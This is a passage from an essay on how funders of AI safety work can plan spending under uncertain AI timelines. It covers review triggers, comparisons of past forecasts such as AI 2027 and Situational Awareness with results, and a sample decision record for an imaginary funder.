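Surprisingly slow progress should also trigger a review. The trigger should commit the funder to a meeting and a written decision, not to a particular change in spending, since one surprising year may be luck. It shouldn't replace regular reviews. In March 2024 Coefficient Giving said it expected to revisit its split between health and catastrophic risks before the end of 2026, which is a clear commitment but a long time to wait in AI.

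### Checking for overcorrection

A funder embarrassed by having expected AI too late may overcorrect and now expect it too early. The funder can check for this against forecasts made since 2022, some of which overestimated progress while others underestimated it.

*AI 2027* described a rapid takeoff in 2027, and its forecasters graded its predictions for 2025 in early 2026. On the quantitative measures, progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, although most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. At that pace, the takeoff would come between late 2027 and mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff would delay it by about another year. The forecasters' own timelines grew longer during 2025.

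Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* also called it strikingly plausible that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2027. A scorecard published two years later rated three of the essay's eight main predictions as on track, one as wrong, and the other four as still open or too early to judge. Investment had grown even faster than Aschenbrenner expected. The wrong prediction was that openly released models would fade; they were only months behind the best private ones.

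The survey that Epoch AI analysed had similarly mixed results.

| Forecast for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified, fixing software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity tasks | 62% | 82% |
| Revenue rate of three AI companies | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 2% | 0.6% |

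In the survey, people who expected AI to outperform humans at every task by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. Berger's remark that people with short timelines had been much more accurate than he was can still be right, because he was comparing them with his own half-conscious expectation of a slowdown. Most of the survey's respondents followed AI closely, and 90% of them expected such AI by 2040.

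Berger also pointed out that bubbles form when people expect a trend to continue because it has continued so far. More benchmark results may not end the disagreement either, since some people with long timelines expect high scores but doubt that those scores mean much for ordinary work.

In late 2026, informed estimates for AI that can do nearly all human work still range from a few years away to about 2040. Critics accuse earlier funders of planning for a single date, and a funder that planned only for 2028 would be repeating that mistake.

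### A record for a reviewer in 2035

According to Berger, Open Philanthropy's grant-makers already write down and track predictions about the grants they approve. A record of the whole portfolio needs a little more than that. The example below is for an imaginary funder, and its figures are invented except for Coefficient Giving's spending.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date and decision | 15 December 2026. For 2027 we will spend $6 million on short-horizon work, $6 million on long-horizon work and $8 million on work useful in both cases. |
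| Milestone | AI that can do 90% of today's remote office jobs for no more than people charge. |
| Probability | 35% by the end of 2030, 60% by 2035 and 75% by 2040. Our five forecasters ranged from 15% to 60% for 2030. |
| Leverage | If the milestone arrives by 2030, a dollar of short-horizon work does twice as much good as a dollar of long-horizon work does if it arrives later. Plausible range: one to four times. |
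| Sensitivity | At 15% for 2030, we would cut short-horizon work to about $3 million. At 60%, we would raise it to $9 million. |
| Best objection | One adviser thinks AI companies would pay for most of our short-horizon projects anyway. We asked three applicants, and two had no other offer. |
| Other funders | Coefficient Giving spent $157 million on technical safety in 2025. We found little money for long-horizon theory. |
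| Rejected | $3 million for a lobbying campaign, because we couldn't tell whether the law would help. |
| Possible harm | Our testing grants could help companies to build more capable models. We will ask two outside researchers about this each year. |
| Capacity | Three grant-makers, who could handle $30 million a year. We keep $5 million in government bonds. |
| Predictions | 70% that the new research centre has six full-time researchers by December 2028. 25% that an AI company uses one of its methods by 2030. |
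| Triggers | Two of our four benchmark forecasts miss their 90% ranges in either direction, or our assets fall by 30%. We will meet within 30 days and write down what we decide, even if we change nothing. |
| Conflicts | One trustee's husband works for an AI company. She didn't vote. |
| Next review | December 2028, by people we have never funded or employed. |

The funder should save the memos behind each entry and never edit the original. If its forecast changes, it should add a new dated page so that the reviewer can see what the funder believed and how long it took to act after changing its mind.
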